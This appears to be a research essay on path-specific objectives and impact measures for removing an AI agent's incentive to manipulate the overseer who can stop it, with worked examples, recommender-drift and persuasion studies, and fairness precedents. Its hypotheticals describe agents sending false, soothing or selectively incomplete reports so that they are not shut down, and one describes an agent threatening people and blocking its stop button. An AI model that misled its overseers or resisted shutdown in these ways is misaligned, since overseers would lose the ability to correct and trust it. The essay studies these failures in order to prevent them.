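An ordinary recommender shows pandas because it benefits from the resulting change in its users' interests. A recommender that ignores this change values cats at 0.97 and pandas at 0.66, so it shows cats, as its designers hoped.

If the chance of a click on the first panda post rises to 0.6, the panda sequence is worth about 1.38 clicks with interests unchanged, so both recommenders show pandas. The second recommender chooses them only for their immediate appeal, but it changes users' interests just as much because it shows them the same posts. Farquhar and colleagues worry about a more serious version, in which the content that most interests a user today also happens to radicalise them. They call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work.

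The migration would have the same problem if the designers also rewarded brevity. A short report might omit how the fault could spread, and the overseer would worry less after reading it. The agent would be pursuing brevity, but its reports would consistently push the overseer towards continuing.

### When another variable stands in for the blocked one

Armstrong and Gorman's own objection concerns what an agent learns from its data. In their example, a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player and earns money from what the player buys afterwards. The player knows that a longsword and a more expensive, much flashier sword are equally good. After losing to a stronger opponent with the flashy sword, the player decides that the sword made the difference and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers score the game on what the player would have bought if the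 player's original ranking of the weapons had not changed, everything else being equal. With that ranking, the player would buy the longsword whichever opponent they met, so the game gains nothing by choosing the one with the flashy sword.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Maces and swords require different skills, so a player who loses to a mace both overrates it and starts to learn how to use it. To calculate the new score, the game has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons equally. Its data contain no such player, and they fit equally well with players buying the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned to use it. If the game learns the second explanation, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it pushes the mace as before.

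More varied data might include a few players with the missing combination, but those players could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The game would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

Suppose that after each report, the migration overseer decides whether the agent continues and whether to call in a repair team. In every past case, they called the team exactly when they stopped the agent. The designers hold fixed only the decision about whether the agent continues. If the agent has learned that it earns 10 points when it continues, it expects 6 from the plain report and 5 from the false one, so it tells the truth. But it could have learned that it earns 10 points when nobody calls the team, which fits the past cases just as well. It then expects 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2 from the plain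 report and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the false one. These are the same totals as under the original objective, so the agent lies again.

Tom Everitt, who worked on both path-specific objectives and the theory of incentives behind them, agreed that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive on it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The concept was meant to identify the agent's instrumental goals, so Everitt and colleagues renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", which *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains as what the agent is "both interested and able to control". Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

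Armstrong's answer seems right about the mace, and the new name doesn't resolve that case. The panda recommender has a correct model of its users and a reward that happens to favour harmful posts. The game's model is wrong, which brings back the behaviour the designers tried to remove. Better data could correct the game's model but would not make the panda posts less appealing.

Holtman suggested holding the player's skill fixed as well. In the migration, holding the call to the repair team fixed would also make the plain report the best choice again. But the designers would have to realise that the second decision mattered, and each further variable they fix leaves the agent less able to earn its reward. Holtman remarked that if enough variables were fixed, it would be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

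Holtman also prefers to say that these methods "suppress" an incentive, because others may remain. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans as if its stop button had no effect, so it has no direct incentive to protect the button. But if its goal is to make paperclips, it may plan to threaten people until they help, and the threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive. It would disappear if the overseers could always reach the button first.

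Whether an influence counts as a side effect may also depend more on how the diagram is drawn than on how dangerous the influence is. Carey describes an example from Paul Christiano in which an agent estimates the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows the agent pursuing the reward itself, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment, but if the diagram shows only the step that picks the highest estimate, the effect on the future is a side effect. The machine and its behaviour are the same in both cases, and the effect may be just as finely tuned to the agent's goal.

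### Drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues measured both kinds of influence in a recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, it draws 10 users, with loyal types appearing more often, and a small neural network chooses an article for each. A click earns one point and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever kind of article they see.

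The networks learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection rewards a network for making its users' tastes more predictable, because predictable users bring it higher scores later.

The researchers treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they considered it fair for a service to earn loyalty through good recommendations. Their path-specific versions changed the score used for selection, calculating it as if the network had not influenced preferences. They tried three ways of filling in what the preferences would have been:

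- keeping them as they were at the start
- making each type's favourite article slightly more popular at every step
- simulating how preferences would have developed under random recommendations

Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the researchers used 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the third did slightly better than the others. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and they added less than 15% to the training time. The researchers also tested context swapping, an earlier method that moves networks between groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. It reduced drift at first because it slowed learning, but eventually increased drift by making the recommendations more accurate.

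A network that accurately predicts what people like caused preferences to drift, because it shows people more of what they like and they come to like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Preferences are therefore unstable in this simulation, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety.

The simulation's rules make users more interested in everything they see, so it is weak evidence about how stable real people's preferences are. It is better evidence that an incentive can add to drift that would happen anyway, and that designers can remove the added part with little loss. The researchers could not say how harmful the remaining drift was, because they did not know what good preferences would look like and so had no "oracle" score like the one in the barging experiment.

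### Penalising the influence itself

Carey defines an impact incentive to cover influence whether or not the agent gains from it. Choose a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy π gives

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c

where W_π and W_π′ are the values of W under the two policies. The diagram allows such an incentive if directed paths run from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node. Unlike with an instrumental control incentive, W does not have to lie on the path to the utility. If the decision can't reach W, no policy changes W. If it can't reach any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself.

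In the migration example, silence is the baseline, and δ is 1 if the overseer's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. The path-specific objective leads the agent to send the plain report. At wariness 2, 3, 4 or 5, the overseer would have continued after silence but stops after reading this report, so the expected impact is 0.4. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on the decision, but its report still changes the decision in four cases out of ten. That is desirable here because the overseer asked for a report to make a better decision.

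Designers who want an agent to have less influence on a variable could subtract an impact measure from the agent's score, a penalty of λ times the variable's distance from its baseline. Carey points out that this gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable, because its score then depends on keeping the variable near the baseline.

The effect on the migration is perverse. The soothing report contains all the facts but leaves the overseer with a 0.4 chance of continuing. We assume that the report earns the accuracy point and that the overseer continues after reading it if wariness is 4 or below.

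| What the agent sends | Path-specific total | Chance of changing the decision | Total with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain, accurate report | 6 | 0.4 | 6 − 0.4λ |
| A soothing, accurate report | 6 | 0.1 | 6 − 0.1λ |
| A false, reassuring report | 5 | 0.4 | 5 − 0.4λ |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Without the penalty, the agent has no preference between the plain and soothing reports. With any penalty between 0 and 10, it prefers the soothing one, because that report brings the overseer's decision closer to what it would have been if the agent had sent nothing. Above 10, the agent sends nothing. The designers wanted the agent to influence the overseer less, but the penalty makes the agent choose its words for their effect on the overseer.

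Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers are concerned that an agent might deliberately manipulate something but find other changes acceptable, such as a recommender's users discovering new interests. An impact measure fits better when designers know what value a variable should have and want the agent to defend that value against everyone. For example, they might want a recommender to suppress content from people trying to radicalise its users.

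Removing the agent's incentive to influence an overseer's decision is more suitable than using an impact measure, because nobody wants the decision to stay what it would have been if the agent had said nothing. An impact measure might suit a limit that the overseer set in advance, such as the number of damaged records they would tolerate. But the agent would then have a reason to stop the overseer from changing that limit, even if a colleague gave the overseer a good argument for changing it.

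### Language models that nobody asked to persuade

Some evidence on the stability of human judgement comes from conversations in which a language model was not told to persuade. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had "not gone far enough" (0) or "gone too far" (10). Most of them then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered the question again. Some spoke to a version with no assigned stance, and others to a version told to maintain one of the two stances if it was tenable. A control group only recorded their own views, so the researchers could separate the model's effect from that of thinking aloud.

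The version with no assigned stance still moved opinion in the pro-feminist direction. The other two versions moved people towards their assigned stances, and the shift was larger for the pro-feminist one. The researchers infer that GPT-4o has its own leaning and is most persuasive when arguing for positions that match it.

The model almost always flattered or accommodated its users, which affected how they felt about the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. An overseer's satisfaction with a report may therefore be a poor guide to whether the report has swayed them. Frantzi and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which politically biased models shifted opinions without being instructed to persuade, and biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing.

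Many persuasion experiments can't test stability because they ask the model to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for instance, tells models to advocate one side, which tests whether beliefs are manipulable. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) also asks for persuasion, but it found that OpenAI's o3 model succeeded with a large volume of information, without tailoring it to what its listeners didn't know. If volume alone can persuade people, a long, thorough report might sway an overseer even if the agent never planned to.

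Armstrong estimated that indifference could at best turn manipulation into a random walk. The feminism experiment suggests that the result could be worse, since the model moved people in a consistent direction without being instructed to. A small bias in one direction would matter if the same model wrote reports for thousands of overseers, because the errors would not cancel out. If an agent's style lowered every migration overseer's wariness by one step, the chance of continuing after a plain report would rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

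The experiment doesn't settle whether an overseer's judgement is stable. It measured opinions on a contested question of values, whereas an overseer can check at least some of a report against the facts. Some participants may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, and only harmful changes count against stability. The model wasn't instructed to persuade, but its training may still have rewarded it for steering people.

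A closer test would use tasks where the right decision is known. One group of overseers would read reports from an agent trained on a path-specific objective, and another would have time to inspect the records directly. If the first group wrongly let the agent continue more often than the second, its judgement would be unstable with that agent. If the two groups did equally well, that would not prove that overseers' judgement is stable with other agents or on other tasks.

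## Which diagram and baseline to use, and whether the effect can be measured

The migration example came with a finished diagram and a table of probabilities, but the designers of a real agent would have neither. They would have to decide which variables to draw, pick a default for the blocked variable, and estimate what the overseer would have done under that default, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues list graph discovery and causal estimation among the open challenges for their method, and say that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables at all.

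### Drawing the diagram

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow for. Koen Holtman raised this about Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game, where the diagram showed that the choice of opponent could affect purchases only through the player's ranking of the weapons and knowledge of the game. But an opponent who always wins and steals everything the player owns would also raise purchases, since the player would have to replace it all. Designers who checked that diagram for bad incentives would miss the incentive to choose such an opponent.

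The migration diagram has similar gaps. It shows the report affecting the points from continuing only through the overseer's decision H. If the overseer's manager also reads the report and can overrule a shutdown, the agent can gain by reassuring the manager, and blocking the path through H doesn't remove that incentive.

An accurate diagram can also hide an incentive. In an example that Carey credits to Paul Christiano, a Q-learning agent learns an estimate q(s, d) = E[R | s, d] of the reward R for each state s and decision d. If the diagram has q as the utility node instead of R, the future state is off the path to the utility, and the diagram no longer shows a control incentive on that state.

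Suppose the migration agent has learned from experience that false reports are worth 9, silence 5 and plain reports 2, and it picks the option with the largest number. If the diagram shows it maximising the number in its table, it has no incentive to influence H. It still lies, because false reports earned their 9 from overseers who believed them. Carey hopes that a closer look at causal mechanisms could settle which variables count as decisions, but says that the answer would still depend on what one regards as a mechanism. Designers are probably safer drawing what training rewards than what the trained system computes. A path-specific objective would then change the scores that go into the table.

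### Three baselines

Once the designers have chosen what to block, they need something to put in its place. Farquhar and colleagues offer three options.

| Baseline | What replaces the blocked variable | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The value it would have had under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | A value from a rule for how it usually develops | Knowledge of its usual course |
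| Fixed state | Its value now, or at the start | A record of that value, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline to be the most principled and the other two to be heuristics. In the migration, the designers would apply a policy baseline by choosing a default message and estimating how overseers respond to it. For a state baseline, the designers could look up how often overseers continued after similar faults. A fixed state is harder to apply because H has no value until the overseer decides. The designers would instead have to fix the overseer's beliefs at the moment of asking, which would require adding those beliefs to the diagram and finding a way to observe them.

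The baseline must not depend on the agent's action or its current policy. If it depends on the policy, the usual guarantees that training converges no longer hold. This can easily happen with a state baseline. For example, if the records of past faults come from the agent's own migrations, and the agent has spent a year soothing overseers, the "usual" rate of continuing already reflects that soothing.

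### What doing nothing means for a speaker

A robot can do nothing by standing still, but it is less obvious what doing nothing means for an agent that has been asked a question. The meaning of its silence depends on what overseers have learned to expect from it, and therefore on its policy. If the agent normally answers within seconds, an overseer who hears nothing may suspect that it has crashed or has something to hide, but if it never answers, an overseer learns very little from its silence.

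The designers could use a stock answer as the default instead, but any wording will push the overseer towards either continuing or shutting down. Suppose overseers continue with probability 0.8 after "Work is in progress" and 0.2 after "A fault has occurred". The table compares these defaults with silence under two reward schemes. In the first, the agent gets its point for accuracy as before. In the second, it gets the point only if there is an audit, which happens only after a shutdown, and it loses 0.3 points for the computing time an accurate report takes. A false report and no report always score the same, so they share a column.

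| Default | Accuracy always checked: plain report | False report or nothing | Audit only after shutdown: plain report | False report or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence (0.5) | 6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5 |
| "Work is in progress" (0.8) | 9 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| "A fault has occurred" (0.2) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

Under the first scheme, the default changes only the totals. The plain report always scores one point higher, so the agent is honest even if the designers are badly wrong about how overseers interpret silence. Under the second scheme, whether the agent is honest depends on the default. If q is the chance of continuing after the default, the plain report gains 1 − q from the audit and loses 0.3, so it scores higher only when q is below 0.7.

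The baseline cannot affect the ranking of messages if the gap between any two of them is the same whatever the overseer decides. When the gap depends on the decision, the baseline matters, and the agent may be planning for an overseer who behaves differently from the real one. For example, with "Work is in progress" as the baseline, the agent expects an audit one time in five, but an overseer who reads the plain report will stop the migration nine times out of ten.

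This also makes it risky to speak of how much a path contributes. *Path-Specific Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2022) argues that a path-specific effect is defined for a particular change in the cause, so reversing the change can give an effect of a different size. In the audit scheme, leaving out the computing cost, switching from silence to the plain report adds 0.5 along the accuracy path, because H stays as it was after silence. Switching back subtracts 0.9 along the same path, and neither figure is the path's true share.

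### What no experiment can show

It is easy to estimate how often overseers continue after silence by leaving some questions unanswered and counting how often they continue. Estimation is harder when the objective depends on how the same overseer would have reacted to two different messages.

Suppose the designers drop the accuracy point and the audit and rely on the overseer's opinion. An overseer who thinks the damage tolerable lets the agent continue, and at the end of a completed migration gives the report a rating worth 5 points if it left them with that opinion. Silence earns no rating, and writing a report costs 0.1. The designers block the path from the overseer's belief to H, with silence as the default, but keep the path from belief to rating. The plain report then scores

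5 + 5 × P(would continue after silence, and satisfied by the plain report) − 0.1

In the original version of the example, overseers with wariness 1 to 5 continue after silence, and a plain report satisfies only those with wariness 1. One overseer in ten meets both conditions, so the report scores 5.4, compared with 5 for silence. In the other version, a plain report satisfies only an overseer with wariness 10, who would have stopped after silence. Nobody meets both conditions, so the report scores 4.9 and the agent stays silent.

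The designers cannot tell the two versions apart by running more trials, because in both versions half of the overseers continue after silence and a tenth continue after the plain report. They would have to give the report to an overseer and also withhold it from the same overseer on the same occasion, which is impossible.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this happens. Let X be the action and Y the outcome. Experiments cannot identify the effect if there is some variable W, other than X, with

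1. an open path from X to W,
2. an open path from W to Y, and
3. a blocked path from W to Y.

If there is no such W and no hidden variable influences two of the variables in the diagram, experiments are enough to measure the effect. Farquhar and colleagues reverse this result with a stray "no" when they restate it, but their argument uses it correctly.

Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because it must take the value it would have with X along one path and the value it would have without X along the other. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. A researcher might want to know AZT's effect on survival if the antibiotics worked as they would have without AZT. No trial can measure this effect, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics,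 which makes it a recanting witness. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be measured, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

The proof uses two very small models that give the same result in every possible experiment. In one, W changes whenever X does, while in the other it changes in only one case out of three.

In the rating scheme, the overseer's belief is a recanting witness because the report shapes the belief, which affects both the permitted rating and the blocked decision. Blocking the arrow from the report to the belief would make the effect identifiable but, as before, would leave the agent no reason to inform anyone. If the designers instead score accuracy against the records, there is no recanting witness, and they need only the average response to the default.

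Even with accurate records, the difficulty returns in longer tasks. If the agent repairs part of the database today, the repair affects both tomorrow's score, which is permitted, and what the overseer thinks tomorrow, which is blocked, so the state of the database is now the witness. Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify the effects their objective uses, except those within a single time step.

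### Assumptions that make the effect computable

The criterion covers every model that fits a given diagram, but the effect can still be measured in some of those models. Avin and colleagues note that this is true of linear models. It is also true of the rating scheme if the overseer gives the rating whether or not the migration continues, because the score is then a sum of two parts and the designers can measure the average of each separately.

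Another option is to use a simulator, where the designers can save the random inputs and run the same overseer twice, once with each message. Farquhar and colleagues computed their objective this way. For human overseers, though, the simulator would need a good model of how people respond to reports, so the difficulty shifts to building that model.

We can also split the action in two. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of smoking, which delivers both smoke and nicotine. A nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine, so it shows what smoking does through nicotine alone. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) builds a general theory on separations like this, which future randomised trials could test. In the migration, the agent's report could go to the checker while the overseer gets the default message, which would be an experiment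 with a measurable result. This fails for the rating scheme, because both messages would have to go to the same mind. The 2020 paper likewise finds that its approach and nested counterfactuals diverge when there is a recanting witness.

Without such an experiment, the standard assumption is sequential ignorability. If m is the message, d the default and b the overseer's belief, it allows the calculation

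E[U_{m, B_d}] = Σ_b E[U | m, b] P(b | d)

For each belief, the designers find the average score when the agent sends m and the overseer holds that belief, then weight it by how common the belief is after the default. This requires that no unmeasured trait affects both belief and score. Unmeasured wariness would violate this condition if it affected overseers' beliefs and also led them to give the agent harder tasks.

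When an effect is not identifiable, blocking more paths can produce one that is. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because the new effect is not the one we wanted to measure. They would rather measure the missing variable, calculate bounds, or use a wider set of paths whose effect is known to be at least as large. Blocking all influence on the overseer's belief in the rating scheme would be an example of redefining success.

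Farquhar and colleagues point out that all their approximations remove the control incentive, even when inaccurate, because none leaves a path from the action to the delicate state. An agent scored with the wrong value for H may choose a poor report, as in the audit scheme, but it won't do so in order to change H.

### Inferring what people would have wanted

Designers cannot run an experiment to observe the clicks that a recommender's users would have made with their original opinions, but Carey points to work suggesting that they could estimate them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) infer users' preferences from their past choices. They assume a known rule linking preferences to choices: the more an item engages people, the more often they pick it. They then train a neural network to predict a user's next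 preferences from what the system has offered and what the user has chosen. With that model, they can simulate the same users under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose real preferences they could look up, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The network predicted preferences almost as well as a method that knew exactly how those preferences changed. It still did fairly well when the researchers gave it the wrong rule for how users make choices. The wrong rule also made its predictions of users' choices less accurate, which designers could check with real people too.

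They used two baselines: each user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They call the second "natural" and use it to approximate the preferences of someone who could see all the content and choose freely. They then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores: engagement judged by the user's preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by their "natural" preferences. The first score still gives some reward for engagement under preferences the system itself produced, so this objective discourages preference shifts, whereas a path-specific objective would ignore them.

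| Recommender, trained on the learned user model | Engagement | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 6.40 | 3.36 |
| All three scores | 5.48 | 15.52 |

These are the true values. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but rated the first too favorably, with a sum of 7.17. An error in this direction is awkward for an auditor, who would most want the model to catch the manipulative system.

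Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the same results with real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world. An overseer's preferences are even harder to estimate, because a recommender has thousands of choices from each user to learn from, while an overseer may make only a few decisions a month, about faults that differ each time. An overseer who stops the migration may think the damage is severe, or may think it is mild and be cautious by nature. The designers could learn more by asking overseers what they believe before and after each report, though asking may change how they read it.

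### The precedent in fairness research

Researchers on algorithmic fairness were already arguing about which causal paths to permit or forbid before anyone applied the idea to AI incentives. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, along disallowed paths. In their example, a construction firm may hire on the results of a strength test, even though gender affects those results, but may not let gender count directly or through the number of children an applicant has. The same test would be unfair for accountants, so which paths to forbid is, in their words, a "domain specific issue".

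*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often partly because they applied to more competitive departments. Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of gender through choice of department as fair. Their method sets gender to a baseline value along the unfair paths and corrects the variables those paths affect, while keeping the other information about each applicant.

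Such constraints can reduce accuracy only slightly. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the direct effect of race multiplied the predicted odds by 1.3. Nearly eliminating that effect reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0%. But they assumed, for illustration, that it is fair to use prior convictions. Someone who thinks that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct would also forbid the path from race through prior convictions, and the data can't settle that disagreement.

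Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) makes this a general objection. If the chosen paths lead to decisions we already consider fair, the choice was right only in a "tautological way", and if they don't, we choose again. The moral judgement therefore comes first, and the causal method adds little. Choosing a baseline raises the same problem. Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7, might have a white counterpart with 3.7, with 3.9 after adjusting for the racial gap at his school, or with 3.82 at a whiter school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. The causal facts don't determine which of them Jamal should be compared with. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the diagram itself, arguing that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to belong to a sex in a given society, so an arrow from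 one to the other misdescribes both.

The defenders concede most of the first point. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, decline to defend any particular choice of paths, and say their framework can enforce whatever constraints it is given, as long as the effects are identifiable. I think this reply is fair as far as it goes. A method that applies a moral judgement consistently over thousands of decisions is useful even if the judgement came from elsewhere, and a diagram at least lets critics see which path they disagree about.

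Farquhar and colleagues likewise call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. For an overseer, part of that decision is easy, because few people would want an agent to benefit from misleading the person who can stop it. Better measurement would not settle whether the agent may benefit when an overseer sees good work and lets it continue. Farquhar and colleagues rule this out, while the narrower option in *The Veto Variable* would allow it.

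## Whether the content of a message can be separated from its manner

In the migration diagram the agent's report is a single node, so the designers have to keep or block all of its influence on the overseer's beliefs. If they split it into two nodes, one for what the report asserts and one for its wording, order, emphasis and tone, they could keep the path through the first and block the path through the second. The agent could then gain by telling the overseer something useful but not by soothing them. Path-specific objectives can extend to ordinary language in this way only if a report can be divided into these two parts.

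### Three accurate reports of one fault

Suppose the migration has copied 100,000 records. A fault has damaged 4,000 of them and will damage more if the migration continues. The agent can send any of three reports, and every sentence in them is true.

| Report | Text | Chance that the overseer continues |
|---|---|---|
| Damage first | 4,000 of the 100,000 records are damaged. The fault is still active. The other 96,000 records are intact. | 0.1 |
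| Good news first | Fully 96,000 of the 100,000 records are intact. Only 4,000 are damaged. The fault is still active. | 0.4 |
| Warning left out | Of the 100,000 records, 96,000 are intact and 4,000 are damaged. | 0.7 |

The designers again reward the agent with the overseer's rating and hold H at its value after silence. Before rating a report, the overseer checks that each sentence is true but doesn't notice what the report leaves out. The first two reports get totals of 6 and 6.5, like the plain and soothing reports earlier. The third gets a rating of 1.6 and a total of 6.6, the highest of the three, so the agent leaves out the warning.

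The designers could block the path through manner by having a second person rate only a list of the report's assertions, which a program writes in neutral words and a fixed order. This experiment is feasible because nobody has to react to two versions of the same report.

| Report | Total, rating the report as written | Total, rating the neutral list |
|---|---|---|
| Damage first | 6 | 6 |
| Good news first | 6.5 | 6 |
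| Warning left out | 6.6 | 6.3 |

The first two reports produce the same list, so the agent no longer gains by opening with the good news. The third produces a shorter and less worrying list. We assume this list gets a rating of 1.3, so the agent still leaves out the warning.

The designers can vary order and emphasis while keeping the assertions fixed, but they can't do this with omission, because leaving out the warning changes both what the report asserts and what stands out in the rest. If the designers treat the choice of facts as content, the agent gains by choosing the facts that serve it best. If they treat it as manner, they have to replace the agent's choice with a default, such as a list of facts that every report must cover. All three reports would then get the same rating, but only because the designers knew in advance to ask whether the fault was active. Requiring every fact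 wouldn't help, because details such as the time each record was copied would bury the warning.

Tone can also carry information. If an agent writes urgently only about severe faults, an overseer who has noticed this can judge severity from the tone, and the neutral list loses that information. In the loan experiment, tone let an applicant's nationality influence a later decision, which did harm. Neutral wording would remove both the useful signal and the harmful one.

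### What the overseer infers from what is missing

If an overseer asks whether it is safe to continue, and the agent replies only that 96,000 records are intact and 4,000 are damaged, the overseer will probably conclude that the fault has stopped. The agent didn't say so, but the overseer assumes that a helpful agent would have mentioned an active fault. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for meaning that a listener infers beyond the literal words by assuming that the speaker is trying to be informative and relevant.

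A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The agent could add "and the fault is still active" without making the original sentence false. Checking each sentence of a report for truth therefore doesn't catch misleading implicatures. For example, "Some of the records are damaged" is literally true even if all of them are, but most listeners would infer that some are intact.

Order can create implicatures too. "The server restarted and 4,000 records failed" suggests that the restart caused the failures, while "4,000 records failed and the server restarted" suggests that the restart was a response to them. Both sentences assert the same two events. A program that sorted assertions into a fixed order could therefore change what the overseer believes about the cause, even though it kept every assertion. Varying the order is safer in a report of separate facts, such as the counts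 in the example, than in an account of what happened.

If the designers count implicatures as content, the program has to write down what the overseer would infer, which depends on what the overseer expects of this agent. An overseer who knows that the agent never mentions active faults, for example, will infer nothing from the missing warning. If the designers count implicatures as manner, the neutral list is supposed to remove them, but readers tend to assume that a list includes everything important, so the list has implicatures of its own.

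A form can prevent some of the assumptions an overseer might make when a report leaves something out. If the form has a line for whether the fault is active, and the program fills in "not stated" when the report omits this, the overseer has no reason to assume that the fault has stopped. This works only for questions that are on the form.

### Treating features of a text as causes

Social scientists have a related problem when they want to know how one feature of a text affects its readers. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a feature a latent treatment, because readers receive the whole text and researchers have to identify the feature within it. Giving texts to readers at random is not enough to isolate the feature. Suppose researchers randomly assigned archived reports to overseers. The groups of overseers would be comparable, but the reports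 with a reassuring tone might also describe milder faults, in which case the researchers would attribute the effect of those milder faults to the tone.

Researchers also have to decide which features to measure. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue that nearly all causal claims about texts depend on reducing each text to a few features. If researchers discover the features and estimate their effects with the same data, they may find patterns that are only noise. A subtler problem is that the choice of features would then depend on which texts people happened to receive and how they responded. Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data, using one part to find the features and the other to estimate their effects.

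*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant et al., 2020) considers texts that people have already written and defines a linguistic property's effect in terms of what the writer intended, for example to make a complaint polite. That definition suits an agent that soothes on purpose better than one that has picked up a soothing style. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) have a language model produce the texts so that they can use its internal representation of each text to separate the feature of interest from the others.

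*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin et al., 2024) divides a text into focal language, which carries the feature being studied, and everything else. The isolated effect is the average effect of the focal language over all possible variations of the rest. If researchers model the rest badly, they leave out context that matters and get a biased estimate.

Designers could use an average like this to learn whether reports that put good news first generally reassure overseers. It is less useful for scoring a particular report, because a path-specific objective depends on how that report would have affected overseers if its manner had been replaced. Putting the damage last may make little difference in a three-sentence report but a large difference in a thirty-page one.

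### Rewriting a text twice

A more direct approach is to have a language model rewrite a text with one attribute changed, then compare the results. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgment. It aims to measure how much a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or positive sentiment.

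Comparing the average scores of answers with and without the attribute can mislead, because longer answers may also be more helpful. A single rewrite can mislead too, because the model doing the rewriting changes things that nobody asked it to change. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice:

1. Take an answer and note whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
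3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the differences over many answers.

For an answer y that has the attribute, the difference in step 4 is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward model's score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. The original answer's score does not appear. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so any habit it applies to everything cancels out.

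Reber and colleagues tested this with film reviews and an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the errors unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the corrections and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimates from the other two methods moved away from zero.

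The same method suggested that the apparent preference of some reward models for long answers may be mostly an artefact of the naive comparison. (It is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.)

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. Fixing typos satisfies the first assumption if the model fixes them in both directions.

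Another of their examples shows how easily a change of form can alter a fact. The original review began "My girlfriend". To make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o wrote "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend". The reward model's score barely changed, so the error didn't harm the estimate. But an overseer might care a good deal about a similar error in a report, such as "lost" becoming "delayed".

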